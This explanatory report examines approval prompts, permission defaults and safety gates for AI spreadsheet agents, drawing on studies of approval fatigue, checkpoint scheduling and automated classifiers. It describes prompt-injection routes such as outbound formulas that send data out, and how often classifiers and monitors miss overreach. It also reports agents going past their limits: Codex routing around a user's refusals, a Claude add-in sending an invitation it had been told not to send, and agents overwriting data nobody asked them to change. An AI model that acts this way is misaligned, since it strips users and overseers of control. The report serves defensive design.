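Instructions are the easiest option to set up. A user can type "ask me before changing any assumptions" today, and the model may apply it sensibly to a case that no fixed rule covers. But nothing blocks the edit if the model makes it without asking. Michael and Roesner classify systems that rely on the agent's best efforts as having no known enforcement.

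*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* found 56 reports in which an agent failed to follow the user's instructions. In 38, the agent ignored the instructions, and in 28, the software removed them from the agent's working context when it condensed a long session (some reports involved both). A better model might ignore fewer instructions, but it can't follow those that are no longer in its context. Instructions are therefore useful for stating preferences but unsuitable as the only barrier to an outbound formula.

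The tool layer can enforce a rule regardless of what the model decides. OpenAI's whitepaper describes limits on the details of a tool call, such as a rule that an agent may share files only with addresses in an approved domain. *Agenra* (2026), a research system, also checks each call against the state of the task and uses up the approval before the tool runs, so an approval to write 8% to B2 can't cover a second write. The system confirms that an approval exists, but not that the reviewer made a good decision.

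The ChatGPT for Google Sheets case shows the weakness of the tool layer, which may have no further control over a script once a call has started it. Each developer also builds a separate gate, so a company that uses three spreadsheet agents has to configure and test three gates.

The document application is the best place to check changes to the workbook, because edits from a sidebar, a script or another add-in all have to pass through it. It can also calculate an edit's effect on profit before committing it. The banner in Google Sheets already works at this level, since it blocks outbound functions regardless of who or what entered them.

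*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* similarly argues for moving checks on coding agents into the filesystem, the part of the computer that reads and writes files. Its filesystem, YoloFS, matched the usual 99% success rate on 112 routine tasks while interrupting users less. That is encouraging for spreadsheets, although a filesystem handles whole files and doesn't identify the formulas or forecasts inside them.

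A gate built into the application may be unable to tell the agent's edits from the user's if the agent types through the user's account. Asking users to approve their own typing would be intolerable, so agents need a separate identity that the application can recognise. The application also has no access to the user's request unless the agent's software passes it on, and it can't stop the agent from emailing a forecast from the spreadsheet.

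PromptArmor notes in its guide to spreadsheet agents that existing protections such as rules requiring signed macros don't apply to hidden instructions, which are only text. Microsoft and Google would have to build new checks, and customers can do little except ask for them.

Checking in two places catches errors that either check alone would miss. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026) put one check in the tool layer and another in the system that stores the data. In one set of tests, the first blocked six attempts and the second blocked three more, including one where someone had withdrawn permission after the first check. The two checks covered all 131 attempted writes, including those by a tool that the approval settings had left out. In the sample workbook, a finance director might lock the forecast just after the user approves the 8%, and only a check at the moment of writing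 would catch the lock.

Email and other actions outside the workbook need a gate elsewhere. *Kairos* (2026) puts a monitor at the boundary of the system the agent runs on, where it checks every channel in both directions. The monitor can hold an action while the agent continues provisionally, except when the agent needs a real result, such as the contents of a web page. If the monitor later refuses the action, it has to notify the agent. Otherwise the agent might report that it had updated the growth rate and base further work on a figure that isn't there. A monitor at this boundary could cover messages and web requests as well as edits, but it would have to rely on the spreadsheet program to show how an edit would change the forecast.

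The most dependable arrangement is for the application to check every change to the workbook and the tool layer to check everything else the agent can do. Until spreadsheet makers offer that, a company can reduce the number of routes by disabling scripts and connectors it doesn't need and giving the agent access to one file instead of a whole drive. It should then test the remaining routes, using a workbook with invented data. With approval required, an administrator can ask the agent to change the same cell through the sidebar, a script and a connector, and check each time that the old value stays until someone approves the new one. If scripts are available, the administrator should also start a slow, harmless one and press stop to see whether it halts.

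## How often to ask before people stop reading

A gate that covers every route into a workbook can produce so many prompts that it wastes the user's time, and after a while the user stops reading them. With too few prompts, the agent may build twenty edits on an early mistake, and the user then has to find and repair those edits.

Zhou and colleagues modelled the first half of this problem, the trade-off between interruption and repair. They began by watching eight people supervise commercial agents on tasks such as booking a hotel and turning invoices into a spreadsheet. Most people first checked whether the result looked right. If it didn't, they went through the agent's steps from the beginning to find the problem, corrected the first bad step, and waited while the agent redid the work from there. Seven of the eight disliked checking only at the end, but one participant said they would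 rather do a task themselves than check every step.

### Where to put the checkpoints

A checkpoint is a point in a multi-step task where the agent stops so the user can check the work so far. The model places checkpoints to minimise the time the user can expect to spend before the whole task is correct.

Suppose the user has verified everything up to step i, and the next checkpoint comes after step j. The user will certainly spend time confirming the work at step j. If it is all correct, only the rest of the task remains. If it isn't, they have to find the first bad step, which the model calls m, and the agent has to redo everything from m to j. The redone steps could go wrong too, so the remaining time counts from step m − 1, the last one known to be right. With the same times for every step, the expected total is

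T[i, j] = C + P × V(j) + Σ F(m) × [(m − i) × D + (j − m + 1) × R + V(m − 1)]

C is the time to confirm the work at a checkpoint, D is the time to inspect one step during diagnosis, and R is the time the agent needs to redo one step. P is the chance that steps i + 1 to j are all correct, and F(m) is the chance that the first error comes at step m. The sum is over m from i + 1 to j. V(j) is the expected time from step j to the end with the best choice of later checkpoints, and it is zero if j is the last step. The time the user spends explaining a correction doesn't affect the schedule, because they have to correct every error no matter when they find it.

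Each V depends on later ones, so the program works backwards from the end of the task. It uses dynamic programming, a method that solves the smallest parts of a problem first and reuses the answers. The user always checks the finished task, so the program can first calculate the expected time with one step to go, then with two, and so on back to the start. A 16-step task has 32,768 possible schedules, but the program compares only 136 pairs of i and j.

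Zhou and colleagues illustrate the method with a five-step task whose steps have success rates of 0.7, 0.7, 0.9, 0.85 and 0.85, with C, D and R all equal to 1. In the sample workbook, the last two steps might be writing the new growth rate and updating a chart based on the forecast. Suppose the user has just verified step 3. The agent can stop again after step 4, or continue through step 5 and let the user check both steps together.

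The calculation starts with step 5 alone. The user spends 1 unit confirming it. There is a 0.15 chance that it is wrong, which adds 1 unit of diagnosis, 1 of redoing and another attempt at the same step:

V(4) = 1 + 0.15 × (1 + 1 + V(4)), so V(4) = 1.3 ÷ 0.85 ≈ 1.53

If the agent runs on from step 3 to step 5, there are two ways for the work to be wrong. Step 4 fails with a chance of 0.15. The user then inspects one step, the agent redoes two, and they are back at step 3. Step 4 succeeds and step 5 fails with a chance of 0.85 × 0.15, or 0.1275. In that case the user inspects two steps, the agent redoes one, and they are back at step 4:

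T[3, 5] = 1 + 0.15 × (3 + T[3, 5]) + 0.1275 × (3 + 1.53), so T[3, 5] = 2.0275 ÷ 0.85 ≈ 2.39

If the agent stops after step 4 as well, the user pays for that check every time and still has to check step 5:

T[3, 4] = 1 + 0.85 × 1.53 + 0.15 × (1 + 1 + T[3, 4]), so T[3, 4] = 2.6 ÷ 0.85 ≈ 3.06

This assumes that the agent stops after step 4 on every new attempt. If it switched to continuing without a stop after the first error, the cost would be about 2.96. Either way, the agent should continue without stopping, because the extra check adds a full unit every time and saves work only when step 4 is wrong.

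### Accuracy and the length of the interval

The same calculation shows when the extra stop would be worthwhile. With two steps left and a success rate of p for each, the recursion simplifies to a rule that the agent should stop in between only if

(1 − p) × (R + p × D) > p × C

The left side is the time an early check saves when the first of the two steps is wrong, and the right side is the time it wastes when that step is right. At 85% accuracy, with C and D still at 1, an early check saves time overall only if redoing a step takes at least about 4.8 times as long as confirming it. At 98%, redoing has to take 48 times as long. A more accurate agent should therefore run longer between checks, unless its mistakes are very slow to repair.

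Accuracy has a large effect on how often to check during a longer task. In a simulated 16-step image-editing task, Zhou and colleagues found that the best schedule had a checkpoint after nearly every step when accuracy was 70% or lower. The number of checkpoints fell quickly above 80%, and at 99% only the final check remained. When they made four steps in the middle less reliable, the checkpoints clustered there. A spreadsheet gate could also check more often while the agent interprets a messy import than while it fills a column with a formula the user has already seen.

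Software can also adjust the interval as its estimate of the agent's accuracy changes. Zhou and colleagues suggest starting with an estimate from benchmarks and updating it after each success or failure. For example, the starting estimate might be equivalent to 17 successes in 20 steps, or 85%. After 20 more correct steps, it would be 37 out of 40, or 92.5%, and the agent could go further before stopping. The weakness of this method is that it relies on the user to identify failures. If someone approves 20 steps without reading them, the estimate rises just as much, and the software asks for approval less often just when the user has stopped catching mistakes.

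### The experiment and its limits

To test the model, Zhou and colleagues asked 48 people from a university community to supervise a simulated agent in three settings: online shopping, image editing and the cooking game Overcooked. The tasks had 8, 12 and 16 steps. Each person did every kind of task twice, once with the model's checkpoints and once with a single check at the end. The researchers varied the order and changed the content between attempts, but kept the error in the same place.

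The checkpoints cut the average time by 13.54%, from 264.7 seconds to 228.9. The reduction was 17% in shopping, 16% in the cooking game and 7% in image editing. Afterwards, 39 of the 48 participants (81%) said they preferred the intermediate checks, and 7 preferred a single check at the end.

The benefit depended heavily on when the error occurred. Checkpoints cut the time by about 29% when the agent went wrong early and by about 2% when it went wrong in the middle, but increased it by 4.5% when the error came late. Every run in this comparison contained an error. At the accuracy rates the researchers gave the agent, about a third of real runs would have none, and the extra checks would only add time to those runs, so the average saving in use would probably be smaller than 13.54%.

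The researchers compared the model's schedule with a single check at the end because that was the usual practice, so the experiment doesn't show that people need this particular schedule. In a separate simulation, they compared it with schedules that placed checkpoints at random. It did only slightly better than the best random schedule, which had about as many checkpoints. For tasks whose steps are about equally reliable, getting the number of checks roughly right seems to matter more than their exact positions.

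The model also assumes that a step is clearly right or wrong and that the user recognises an error when they see one. In 5 of the 40 trials in the earlier study, participants failed to identify an error. Spreadsheet errors can be much harder to recognise than a missing item in a shopping cart, since a growth rate of 8% looks as plausible as one of 7%.

A more serious limit is that the model assumes the agent can repair every error by redoing some steps, but it can't repair an outbound formula this way. A scheduled checkpoint also comes too late for such an action, because the user reaches it after the steps before it have run. A gate therefore needs a forced stop before any irreversible action, regardless of the schedule or the agent's past accuracy. Zhou and colleagues leave such mandatory checkpoints to future work.

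### What people do with repeated requests

The schedule assumes that users check the tenth request as reliably as the first. Research on older security prompts gives good reason to doubt this. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites studies of Android permission requests, which found that people paid limited attention to the requests and understood them poorly. Studies of browser warnings, including a large field study by Akhawe and Felt in 2013, found that a warning's presentation affected how people responded. Other work on security messages found habituation, in which people respond less to a message the more often they see it.

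Salerno and colleagues studied whether software practitioners treat requests from agents in the same way. Between June and August 2026, they interviewed 18 people who used agents such as Claude Code and Codex. They coded the transcripts for recurring themes and used those themes to write a survey. Of the 115 respondents, 107 answered the questions about permissions.

Of those 107, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them, and 20.6% said they approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee worried about permissions at first but stopped caring after many similar requests. Another complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeated the purpose of using an agent. Deadlines also made people less careful.

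These are self-reports from volunteers recruited through professional contacts and social media, and they probably overstate how careful people are. For instance, 70.1% said they paid close attention to permissions, well above the share who said they read the requests carefully. The study also can't show how often anyone approved something harmful.

About three quarters of respondents checked requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more carefully than others, and 63.6% did so for unexpected requests. That is a sensible way to divide attention in coding, where many requests are only to read files. It works less well in a spreadsheet, because almost every request the gate shows is to write something.

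Usage data from Anthropic shows a similar pattern. Its spring 2026 account of how it built the automated check in Claude Code reported that users accepted 93% of permission prompts. By August, the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off, and 62% of users had at some point either switched them off or told the software not to ask again about shell commands. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and that people give the agent more freedom as they gain experience. Automatic approval played a part in 80 of the 290 reports of file misuse described earlier.

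If 97% of requests are harmless, a reviewer who reads every one carefully will approve 97% of them, so an approval rate that high doesn't prove that people aren't reading. The only way to tell is to include a request that people should refuse. Anthropic did this through a research vendor, which hired 1,053 professional testers who thought they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command.

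Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the prompt. About 17% refused early in a session, compared with about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Wang and colleagues note that a single request to reorganise part of a program can trigger dozens of prompts, so a developer could reach 50 in one or two tasks.

Anthropic has an interest in this result, because it supports a change the company was making to its product. The testers worked in a test environment with nothing of their own at risk, which may have made them careless. Repetition explains only part of the failure, because more than four in five testers approved the dangerous command even early on. The rarity of dangerous commands may be another cause. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, where harmful requests were common, volunteers refused 45% of them even with the shortest prompt, but the tasks also differed in other ways.

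### The cost of a needless prompt

The one-action test compares p × q × L with the cost of asking. Fatigue lowers q, the chance that the user catches a bad edit. The table shows what happens to two earlier examples if q falls from 0.5 to 0.05, about the catch rate among Anthropic's testers after 50 prompts.

| Edit | Expected saving, q = 0.5 | Expected saving, q = 0.05 | Cost of asking |
|---|---|---|---|
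| Overwriting 400 inputs | 108 seconds | 11 seconds | 20 seconds |
| Adding an outbound formula | $100 | $10 | about $0.33 |

Asking about the 400 inputs now wastes more time than it saves, because the prompt has become so unreliable, even though the edit is as risky as before. For the outbound formula, asking still passes the test, but the prompt now prevents only $10 of a $200 expected loss. A company that relied on it would still bear almost all of the risk while believing that a person had reviewed the formula.

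The test therefore understates c when it counts only the few seconds a prompt takes, because each needless prompt also makes the next important one less likely to work. Suppose 50 routine prompts reduce q from 0.5 to 0.05 just before the agent proposes an outbound formula. Those prompts have cost $90 in lost protection, or $1.80 each. That is more than 20 times the value of the five seconds it takes to dismiss a prompt, if the user's time is worth $60 an hour.

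The smaller decline among Anthropic's testers, from 17% to 5%, would put the damage at $0.48 per prompt, still nearly six times the value of the user's time. If only one session in ten contained an outbound formula, the damage would fall to about $0.05, a little less than the user's five seconds are worth. The damage therefore depends on how often a dangerous edit occurs. A finance team that imports outside data every day has more reason to cut routine prompts than someone who keeps a private budget.

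The sessions run by Zhou and colleagues lasted about 15 minutes, too short to show what happens to attention over a working day. If each check makes later ones less reliable, a designer has a reason to use fewer checks than the model recommends for reversible work and save the user's attention for the forced stops.

### Asking less often

There is only weak evidence that showing people fewer prompts makes them read the remaining ones. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant through a day of email, errands and travel. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions or buying an airport lounge pass.

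One group had to approve or refuse all 18 actions. For a second group, an AI model approved 8 of the requested actions in advance, so participants saw only 10 prompts, including all 7 for actions nobody had requested. The first group blocked 59.6% of the unrequested actions, and the second blocked 53.9%. The shorter list saved about 22 seconds on average, but there was no sign that people used the time to read more carefully.

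A third group wrote their own rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "forbid" for each of four kinds of action. They saw an average of 10.9 prompts and blocked only about 40% of the unrequested actions. Most had chosen "ask" for nearly everything, and they approved two thirds of the unrequested actions they saw. Yan recruited some of this group separately, so comparisons with it are less reliable than the comparison between the other two groups.

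These results are a reason not to assume that ten prompts will get more attention than eighteen. They are weaker evidence about cutting hundreds of prompts to ten. Participants spent about 11 minutes on the whole study, probably too little time for much fatigue to develop. Some of the unrequested actions were also minor enough that a person might have welcomed them. For example, almost everyone approved a call to the airport to confirm the flight.

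Removing prompts for harmless edits, such as formatting, is still worthwhile because it saves time. But the designer has to know which edits are harmless, so it is safer to remove prompts based on the type of effect, such as changes to appearance only, than on how often users have approved something.

The agent can also make fewer requests. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) describes training agents to propose fewer high-access actions when the task doesn't require them. This reduces approval prompts without hiding any action from the user, although a manipulated agent might still propose whatever the attacker wanted.

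Agents also create needless prompts when they respond to a refusal by trying a variation. One practitioner interviewed by Salerno and colleagues refused several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking and carried on another way. The practitioner couldn't tell whether the new method respected the limits they had tried to set. Users should be able to refuse the goal as well as the single call. For example, a user who refuses a formula that fetches outside benchmarks should be able to choose "don't fetch outside data for this task", which would answer the next five requests too.

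### A separate design for rare dangers

If a request to share the file looks the same as a request to change a number, the user can dismiss both out of habit. A gate can use a visibly different prompt for the few actions that can't be undone, as Anthropic did with the red warning in Claude for Excel. Salerno and colleagues recommend that prompts show whether an action can be reversed and how, with a stronger warning or an extra confirmation when it can't.

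The browser research and the finding that practitioners look harder at unexpected requests both support the idea that presentation matters. But neither PromptArmor's retest of the red warning nor the survey measured whether users refuse more bad edits when the prompt is distinctive, so the size of the benefit in a spreadsheet is unknown.

The distinctive warning also has to stay rare. If an analyst who works with live prices saw the red warning for every formula, they would soon start closing it out of habit. An allowlist can prevent this by limiting the warning to unfamiliar destinations. The gate can also make the user think by replacing the "Allow" button with a short list of destinations that includes "none of these", from which they pick the one they intended. That would be irritating for an ordinary edit but reasonable for something that happens once a month.

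### Grouping related edits

Grouping replaces many small questions with one larger one. Checkpoints and plan approval are both forms of grouping, since the user checks several steps together.

The experiment by Zhou and colleagues suggests that each group should be small enough for the user to understand what changed since the last one. A single check at the end puts every step in one group, and participants found it disorienting to search the whole history for the error. With intermediate checkpoints, they spent 38% less time on each confirmation because they had to consider only the most recent steps. Diagnosis time fell by 17% and time spent redoing work by 22%.

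A group should also contain only edits of the same kind. If the agent changes one growth rate, reformats 30 headings and adds an outbound formula, a user who sees all 32 edits in one prompt may judge them by the headings. The gate should let the formatting through, ask about the growth rate, and hold the formula for separate approval. This produces two prompts instead of one, but the second covers the most important edit.

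A broad approval can also let the agent do more than the user intended. One practitioner whom Salerno and colleagues interviewed gave an agent access to a whole workspace so that it could change one project, and the agent changed others too. Approval of a group of edits, like approval of a single edit, should cover only what the prompt showed.

### Letting a classifier decide

The last remedy gives most decisions to a classifier, such as the automated check in Claude Code. Anthropic ran that check on the same dangerous commands that it had shown to the 1,053 testers. Its published totals give this breakdown:

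| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 |

The classifier blocked 89% of the commands, and its performance didn't fall as sessions grew longer. Of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, the testers caught only 6. Asking people to approve everything the classifier allows would therefore add many prompts but very little protection.

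Evidence from real use is weaker. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a severe harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. Users chose which mode to work in, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The harm was also graded by another model.

Classifiers make mistakes too, and designers have to choose between wrongly blocking more routine actions and missing more cases where an agent oversteps its instructions. The classifier Anthropic described in the spring had two stages. A fast first stage wrongly flagged 8.5% of routine actions and missed 6.6% of the cases where an agent had overstepped. A slower second stage reviewed the flagged actions, which cut wrongly blocked actions to 0.4% but raised missed cases to 17%. The figure for missed cases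 is imprecise because it comes from only 52 real examples.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classed it as something the user had agreed to. The user can say whether they agreed. A gate could prompt them only when the two stages disagreed, which by these figures would be about 8% of routine actions. That is manageable in a short task, but possibly still too many prompts for someone who works with agents all day.

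Willison agrees that the automated check is better than constant approval, but points out that it would still have let 11% of the dangerous commands through. Ji and colleagues found a much higher miss rate on deliberately ambiguous tasks, which shows how much performance depends on what the user has made clear. Anthropic itself doesn't consider the check a replacement for careful human review of high-stakes changes.

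Users may also find it hard to predict what a classifier will do. Michael and Roesner found that commercial agents tended towards either frequent prompts or automatic review that gave people little insight or control. A finance team needs to know whether changing an assumption will trigger a question, and it can't be sure with a classifier that only usually flags such changes. This is another reason to use fixed rules for the most dangerous edits.

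Some researchers propose that the software learn each person's preferences. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) describes a system that does this partly by using the choices of people with similar preferences. This could reduce prompts about data that one person shares freely and another never would. But Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approval may reflect tiredness or a deadline. A system that learned from Anthropic's testers would have 910 examples of people approving a dangerous command and 143 of people refusing one. Refusals and edited approvals are better evidence of what someone wants than a quick click on "Allow".

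Anthropic has since widened the default it introduced in August. According to *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), by 12 November interactive Claude Code sessions on every plan used the automated check by default. Claude Code goes back to asking the user after the check has blocked three actions in a row or 20 in a session. Repeated blocks are a good reason to prompt the user because they suggest that something is wrong with the task. In a workbook, three blocked attempts to contact an outside address would justify stopping the agent altogether until the user had looked at the data it had been reading.

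### A schedule for the sample workbook

Suppose the user asks the agent to clean up Benchmarks, work out the median, update the growth rate, build a chart and format the result. This might take 30 writes. If each one needed approval, the user would get 30 prompts in a few minutes, most of them about formatting or routine cleaning.

A better schedule would have the user check once after the agent has cleaned the data and chosen the median, before it changes the forecast, and again at the end. Every step after the first check depends on the median, and in the experiment, catching early errors saved the most time. If the agent proposed an outbound formula, a separate prompt or a block would interrupt the task. In most runs the user would see two prompts, which is few enough to read properly.

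The company could then measure whether people read the approval prompts. Every few weeks, the software could show a harmless test request that any attentive user should refuse, such as one to share the forecast with a made-up outside address. Staff should know about the tests in advance, and the software should explain each one as soon as they answer. The tests add a few prompts, but they would give the company an estimate of q for its own users and prompts. If only one person in twenty refuses the test, the company should stop relying on approval for outbound formulas and block them.

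## Permission given in advance: defaults, session approvals and unattended runs

Agents often edit without asking because somebody gave permission earlier. The user may have clicked "always allow" an hour ago, or the maker may have shipped the product with automatic editing switched on. In either case nobody reviews the edit, so the protection depends on how well the earlier permission fits that edit.

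### What "always allow edits" covers

A standing permission covers certain actions, for a certain time, in certain files. Suppose the user asks the agent to format the headings in Revenue and, at the third prompt, clicks "always allow edits". An hour later, in the same session, they ask the agent to fill in any missing costs from last year's workbook. No costs are missing, but the agent treats the $3.90m in B5 as out of date and overwrites it with $3.60m from the old file. Next year's profit doubles from $0.30m to $0.60m. No prompt appears because the permission to edit also covers overwriting existing values.

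The user was thinking about headings when they gave that permission. The gate would have stopped the overwrite if the permission had covered only changes to appearance, or if it had ended with the formatting job. Restricting the permission to one file would not have stopped the overwrite, because both jobs were in the same workbook, but it would have protected last year's workbook if the agent had decided to correct that too.

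The one-action test shows how much harm a badly fitting permission can do. With the earlier figures, skipping the prompt for a formatting edit saves 5 seconds and gives up protection worth 1.5 seconds, so 30 such edits leave the user 105 seconds better off. Skipping the prompt for one overwrite of 400 inputs saves 20 seconds but gives up protection worth about 130, which wipes out the whole gain. If the same permission lets through a single outbound formula, the expected loss is about $100, while the gain is worth less than $2.

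Copilot Cowork offers "Don't ask again" beside its approval button. According to Microsoft, this skips the prompt for similar actions in the current conversation. But users can reopen an old conversation from their task list, so the permission may last for weeks. Microsoft doesn't define "similar" or limit the permission to one file. A side panel lists the actions the user has approved this way, which makes a forgotten permission easier to find.

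Permissions can also spread between products. Pluto Security, a firm that helps companies adopt AI tools, examined Claude's Office add-ins in mid-2026 and found that they could use any connector the user had set up elsewhere in their Claude account. If a user had connected their calendar for chat, the spreadsheet add-in could use it too. Anthropic had instructed the model that it couldn't send messages or contact outside services, but Claude in PowerPoint, after first declining to send a calendar invitation, sent it after one follow-up request. Anthropic told Pluto that those instructions were product guidance and not a security control.

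### What the products do by default

The four main spreadsheet agents start from different settings, and their makers document them unevenly.

| Product | Starting point | What stays gated during automatic editing | As of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot in Excel | Edits directly, for many users | Nothing that Microsoft lists | April 2026, with the same modes in the current help page |
| Claude for Excel | Not documented | Probably "risky operations" and overwrites | Late 2026 |
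| ChatGPT for Excel and Google Sheets | Asks before making changes | Not documented | Mid-2026 |
| Gemini in Sheets | Presents a plan, then builds | Not documented | April 2026 |

Microsoft added a switch above Copilot's prompt box in Excel with the options "Chat only" and "Allow editing", and turned editing on by default for many users (*What's New in Excel (April 2026)*, 2026). Microsoft still lists separate edit, plan and chat modes, and tells users who regret a change to undo it or go back to an earlier version.

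Cowork is stricter about the same files because Microsoft counts modifying a file there as a sensitive action that needs approval. A user who asks Cowork to change the growth rate should see a prompt, while one who asks Copilot inside Excel may see the new rate appear immediately. The difference makes some sense because a person using the side panel is probably looking at the workbook, but the change has the same effect on the profit forecast either way.

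Anthropic doesn't name a default editing mode for Claude for Excel. Users have evidently been able to choose less supervision, because an earlier Anthropic help page warned of destructive actions "should you allow Claude to act without verifying its actions". Anthropic doesn't specify whether the add-in still asks for confirmation before risky operations when users make that choice.

OpenAI tells customers that ChatGPT asks for permission before it changes a spreadsheet. Its July 2026 help page advises people to duplicate important files first, but doesn't mention "Apply edits automatically", the setting that failed to stop a script in PromptArmor's test. In Google's add-on store, OpenAI also tells users to monitor changes closely to avoid unintended edits. That advice makes most sense if ChatGPT makes some edits without asking.

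On 22 April, Google (2026) announced that Gemini could build and edit whole spreadsheets by drawing up a plan, asking the user to approve it and then carrying it out. The announcement mentions no later approval step, so a user who agrees to "update the assumptions from industry data" may have no chance to reject the change if the agent picks the wrong median.

Some protection comes from the spreadsheet program instead of the agent. Google Sheets blocks outbound functions until an editor allows them once for the file, and Excel warns about external content. Neither program requires approval for an ordinary overwrite, so automatic editing removes the only prompt for one, which is the agent's.

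### Should editing be on by default?

Permissive defaults are easier to justify than the security reports suggest. The user asked for the edit seconds earlier, is usually watching, and can undo most mistakes with one keystroke. A prompt before each cell edit would make the agent slower than typing. Strict defaults can also backfire, as they did in Claude Code, where most users had at some point turned off some or all of the prompts. People who do that out of irritation usually grant much broader permission than a designer would have chosen for them.

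On the other side, people tend to keep the setting they are given. A strict setting prompts users every few minutes, which gives them a reason to loosen it, but a permissive setting doesn't interrupt them, so they may not think about it until something goes wrong. Many also won't foresee what could go wrong. Pluto Security argues that typical users of the Office add-ins, who are more often analysts and salespeople than engineers, don't understand the consequences of how the add-ins behave. Pluto sells help with this problem and didn't survey users, but its claim is plausible because few people who ask for a tidier forecast will be thinking about formulas that contact outside servers.

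Undo helps only if the user notices the mistake. Copilot highlights the cells it changed and marks edited sheets with a green tab, but these marks disappear once the user finishes with that round of edits. Microsoft also advises against using Copilot for decisions in sensitive areas such as finance. That advice is hard to reconcile with letting Copilot edit workbooks directly by default, since many workbooks hold budgets and forecasts.

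A single switch for all edits is too coarse. Letting the agent make small, requested edits by default is reasonable, as long as this default doesn't cover bulk overwrites, replaced formulas, deleted sheets or anything that sends data out. For an unfamiliar workbook, Coherent suggests starting its agent in read-only mode and switching only when the user wants an edit. Switching takes one click, and starting in read-only mode lets the user see how the agent has understood the file before it changes anything.

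### When nobody is there to answer

Microsoft's *Attended and unattended scenarios* distinguishes attended automation, which runs while someone is at the computer and may wait for their decisions, from unattended automation, which runs by itself. A schedule or trigger starts an unattended run. A gate can still stop the agent, but nobody will answer the prompt until later.

Suppose an agent refreshes the sample workbook at 2 a.m. every night. It downloads figures from the trade website, replaces the 40 growth rates in Benchmarks, calculates their median and writes it to B2. One night the download contains only 30 rates and, in place of the other ten, a link to a workbook at an address the company has never used. The publisher may have moved the data, or someone may have tampered with the file. The software has at least four ways to respond.

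| Response | What happens overnight | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse the link | The agent leaves it out and continues | A partial refresh that looks complete |
| Queue the link for later | The agent holds it until someone is at work | Requests pile up and go out of date |
| Pause for up to an hour | The agent waits, then gives up | A half-updated workbook while it waits |
| Act within limits set beforehand | The agent makes only the edits on a list | The list permits something nobody foresaw |

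Refusing the link keeps the company's data from leaving, but the forecast can still be wrong. If the agent carries on with the 30 rates it has, their median might be 9% instead of 8%, and the forecast would show a profit of $0.46m instead of $0.42m, even though the agent had permission for every edit it made. When the software refuses a step, it therefore has to hold back every later step that depends on the refused one.

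Queuing suits work that can wait. The workbook may have changed by the time the user opens the queue in the morning, so the software should recalculate the effects of each action before asking for approval. It should also merge repeats, so that a link that appears five nights in a row produces one question with a count. Queuing is less suitable for actions that could be used to steal data, because a tired user with 12 items to clear before a meeting may approve them all.

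A pause is useful if someone is on call or the task runs in office hours. At 2 a.m. it mostly delays the outcome, and colleagues in another time zone might open Benchmarks while it is only half updated. If no one answers before the time runs out, the software must treat the request as refused, because otherwise an attacker would only have to make sure that it arrived at night.

Limits set in advance are enough for ordinary nights. Here they could let the agent read from one web address, write numbers to the 40 cells in Benchmarks and to B2, and change the growth rate by at most one percentage point. The software should measure that change from the last rate a person approved. If it measured from the previous night's rate, the agent could raise the growth rate from 8% to 13% in five nights without breaking the rule, and the profit forecast would reach $0.62m.

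The unexpected link falls outside those limits, and nobody asked for it, so the gate should block it. The agent should keep Benchmarks and B2 unchanged, continue with any unrelated work, and leave a message that ten rates are missing. To avoid a partial update, it must check the whole download before writing anything. The software should also put a date beside the growth rate, so anyone who opens the forecast at 8 a.m. can see that the figure is a day old.

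### Scheduled tasks in Copilot Cowork

Cowork lets a user schedule up to five recurring prompts by describing them in ordinary language. When the user activates one, they can run it immediately, so that they can watch and approve its actions, or wait for the first scheduled time. Running it immediately is an easy and useful test, but it shows only how the task behaves with that day's data. A strange link may not appear until a much later run.

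Microsoft's *Get started with Cowork*, updated in August 2026, adds that Copilot may ask for the approvals a recurring task needs during setup, so the task can later run unattended. The user is then approving actions on data that doesn't exist yet. Microsoft doesn't describe how specific these approvals are, such as whether permission to edit the forecast also covers adding an external link to it. If Cowork still needs an answer, the task's status changes to "Needs user input", which amounts to a pause with no stated time limit.

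Some limits apply whatever the user has approved. According to Microsoft's *Copilot Cowork common questions*, Cowork can't delete files or folders in OneDrive or SharePoint, so a scheduled run can't delete the workbook, though it could still enter the wrong numbers.

Other limits exist only as written instructions. One sample task in Microsoft's *Updates to Scheduled Prompts in Copilot Chat* ends with "Do not change my calendar", and another includes an instruction to ask for approval before sending replies. During an unattended run, nobody is there to notice if the model breaks these instructions, so the company should also remove the agent's access to whatever it mustn't change.

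A task can also start in response to an event. *(Co)work in Progress*, Microsoft's release log for Cowork (ilyagrebnov, 2026), describes a task that begins whenever a customer emails about a contract renewal. Cowork reads the thread, collects the deal terms and models the options in Excel. By default, such tasks draft their output and wait for approval, and the user decides how much freedom each trigger gets.

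That default matters more for a task triggered by email than for the nightly refresh. Anyone who can email the user can start the task, supply the text the agent reads, and try again with different wording as often as they like. If the task could edit the live forecast on its own, outsiders could trigger changes to it. Having the task write to a separate draft workbook, which the user checks before copying anything across, keeps most of the convenience.

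Scheduled tasks also keep running after people forget about them. Cowork has the permissions of the person it acts for, so if that person gains access to the payroll folder in March, a task they wrote in January may be able to read it too. A standing permission for an unattended run should expire, perhaps after 90 days. If its owner changes jobs before then, it should pass to a named colleague or end.

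### What administrators can control

Administrators can generally switch an agent off, but they have less control over when it asks for approval. Copilot in Excel has no separate off switch because Microsoft ties it to the settings for Copilot Chat. OpenAI offers one role-based setting that covers both Excel and Google Sheets. Microsoft's *Copilot Cowork now available in Frontier* says that Cowork's first preview was on by default for eligible organisations and that administrators didn't need to do anything. Administrators can exclude particular users and restrict plugins.

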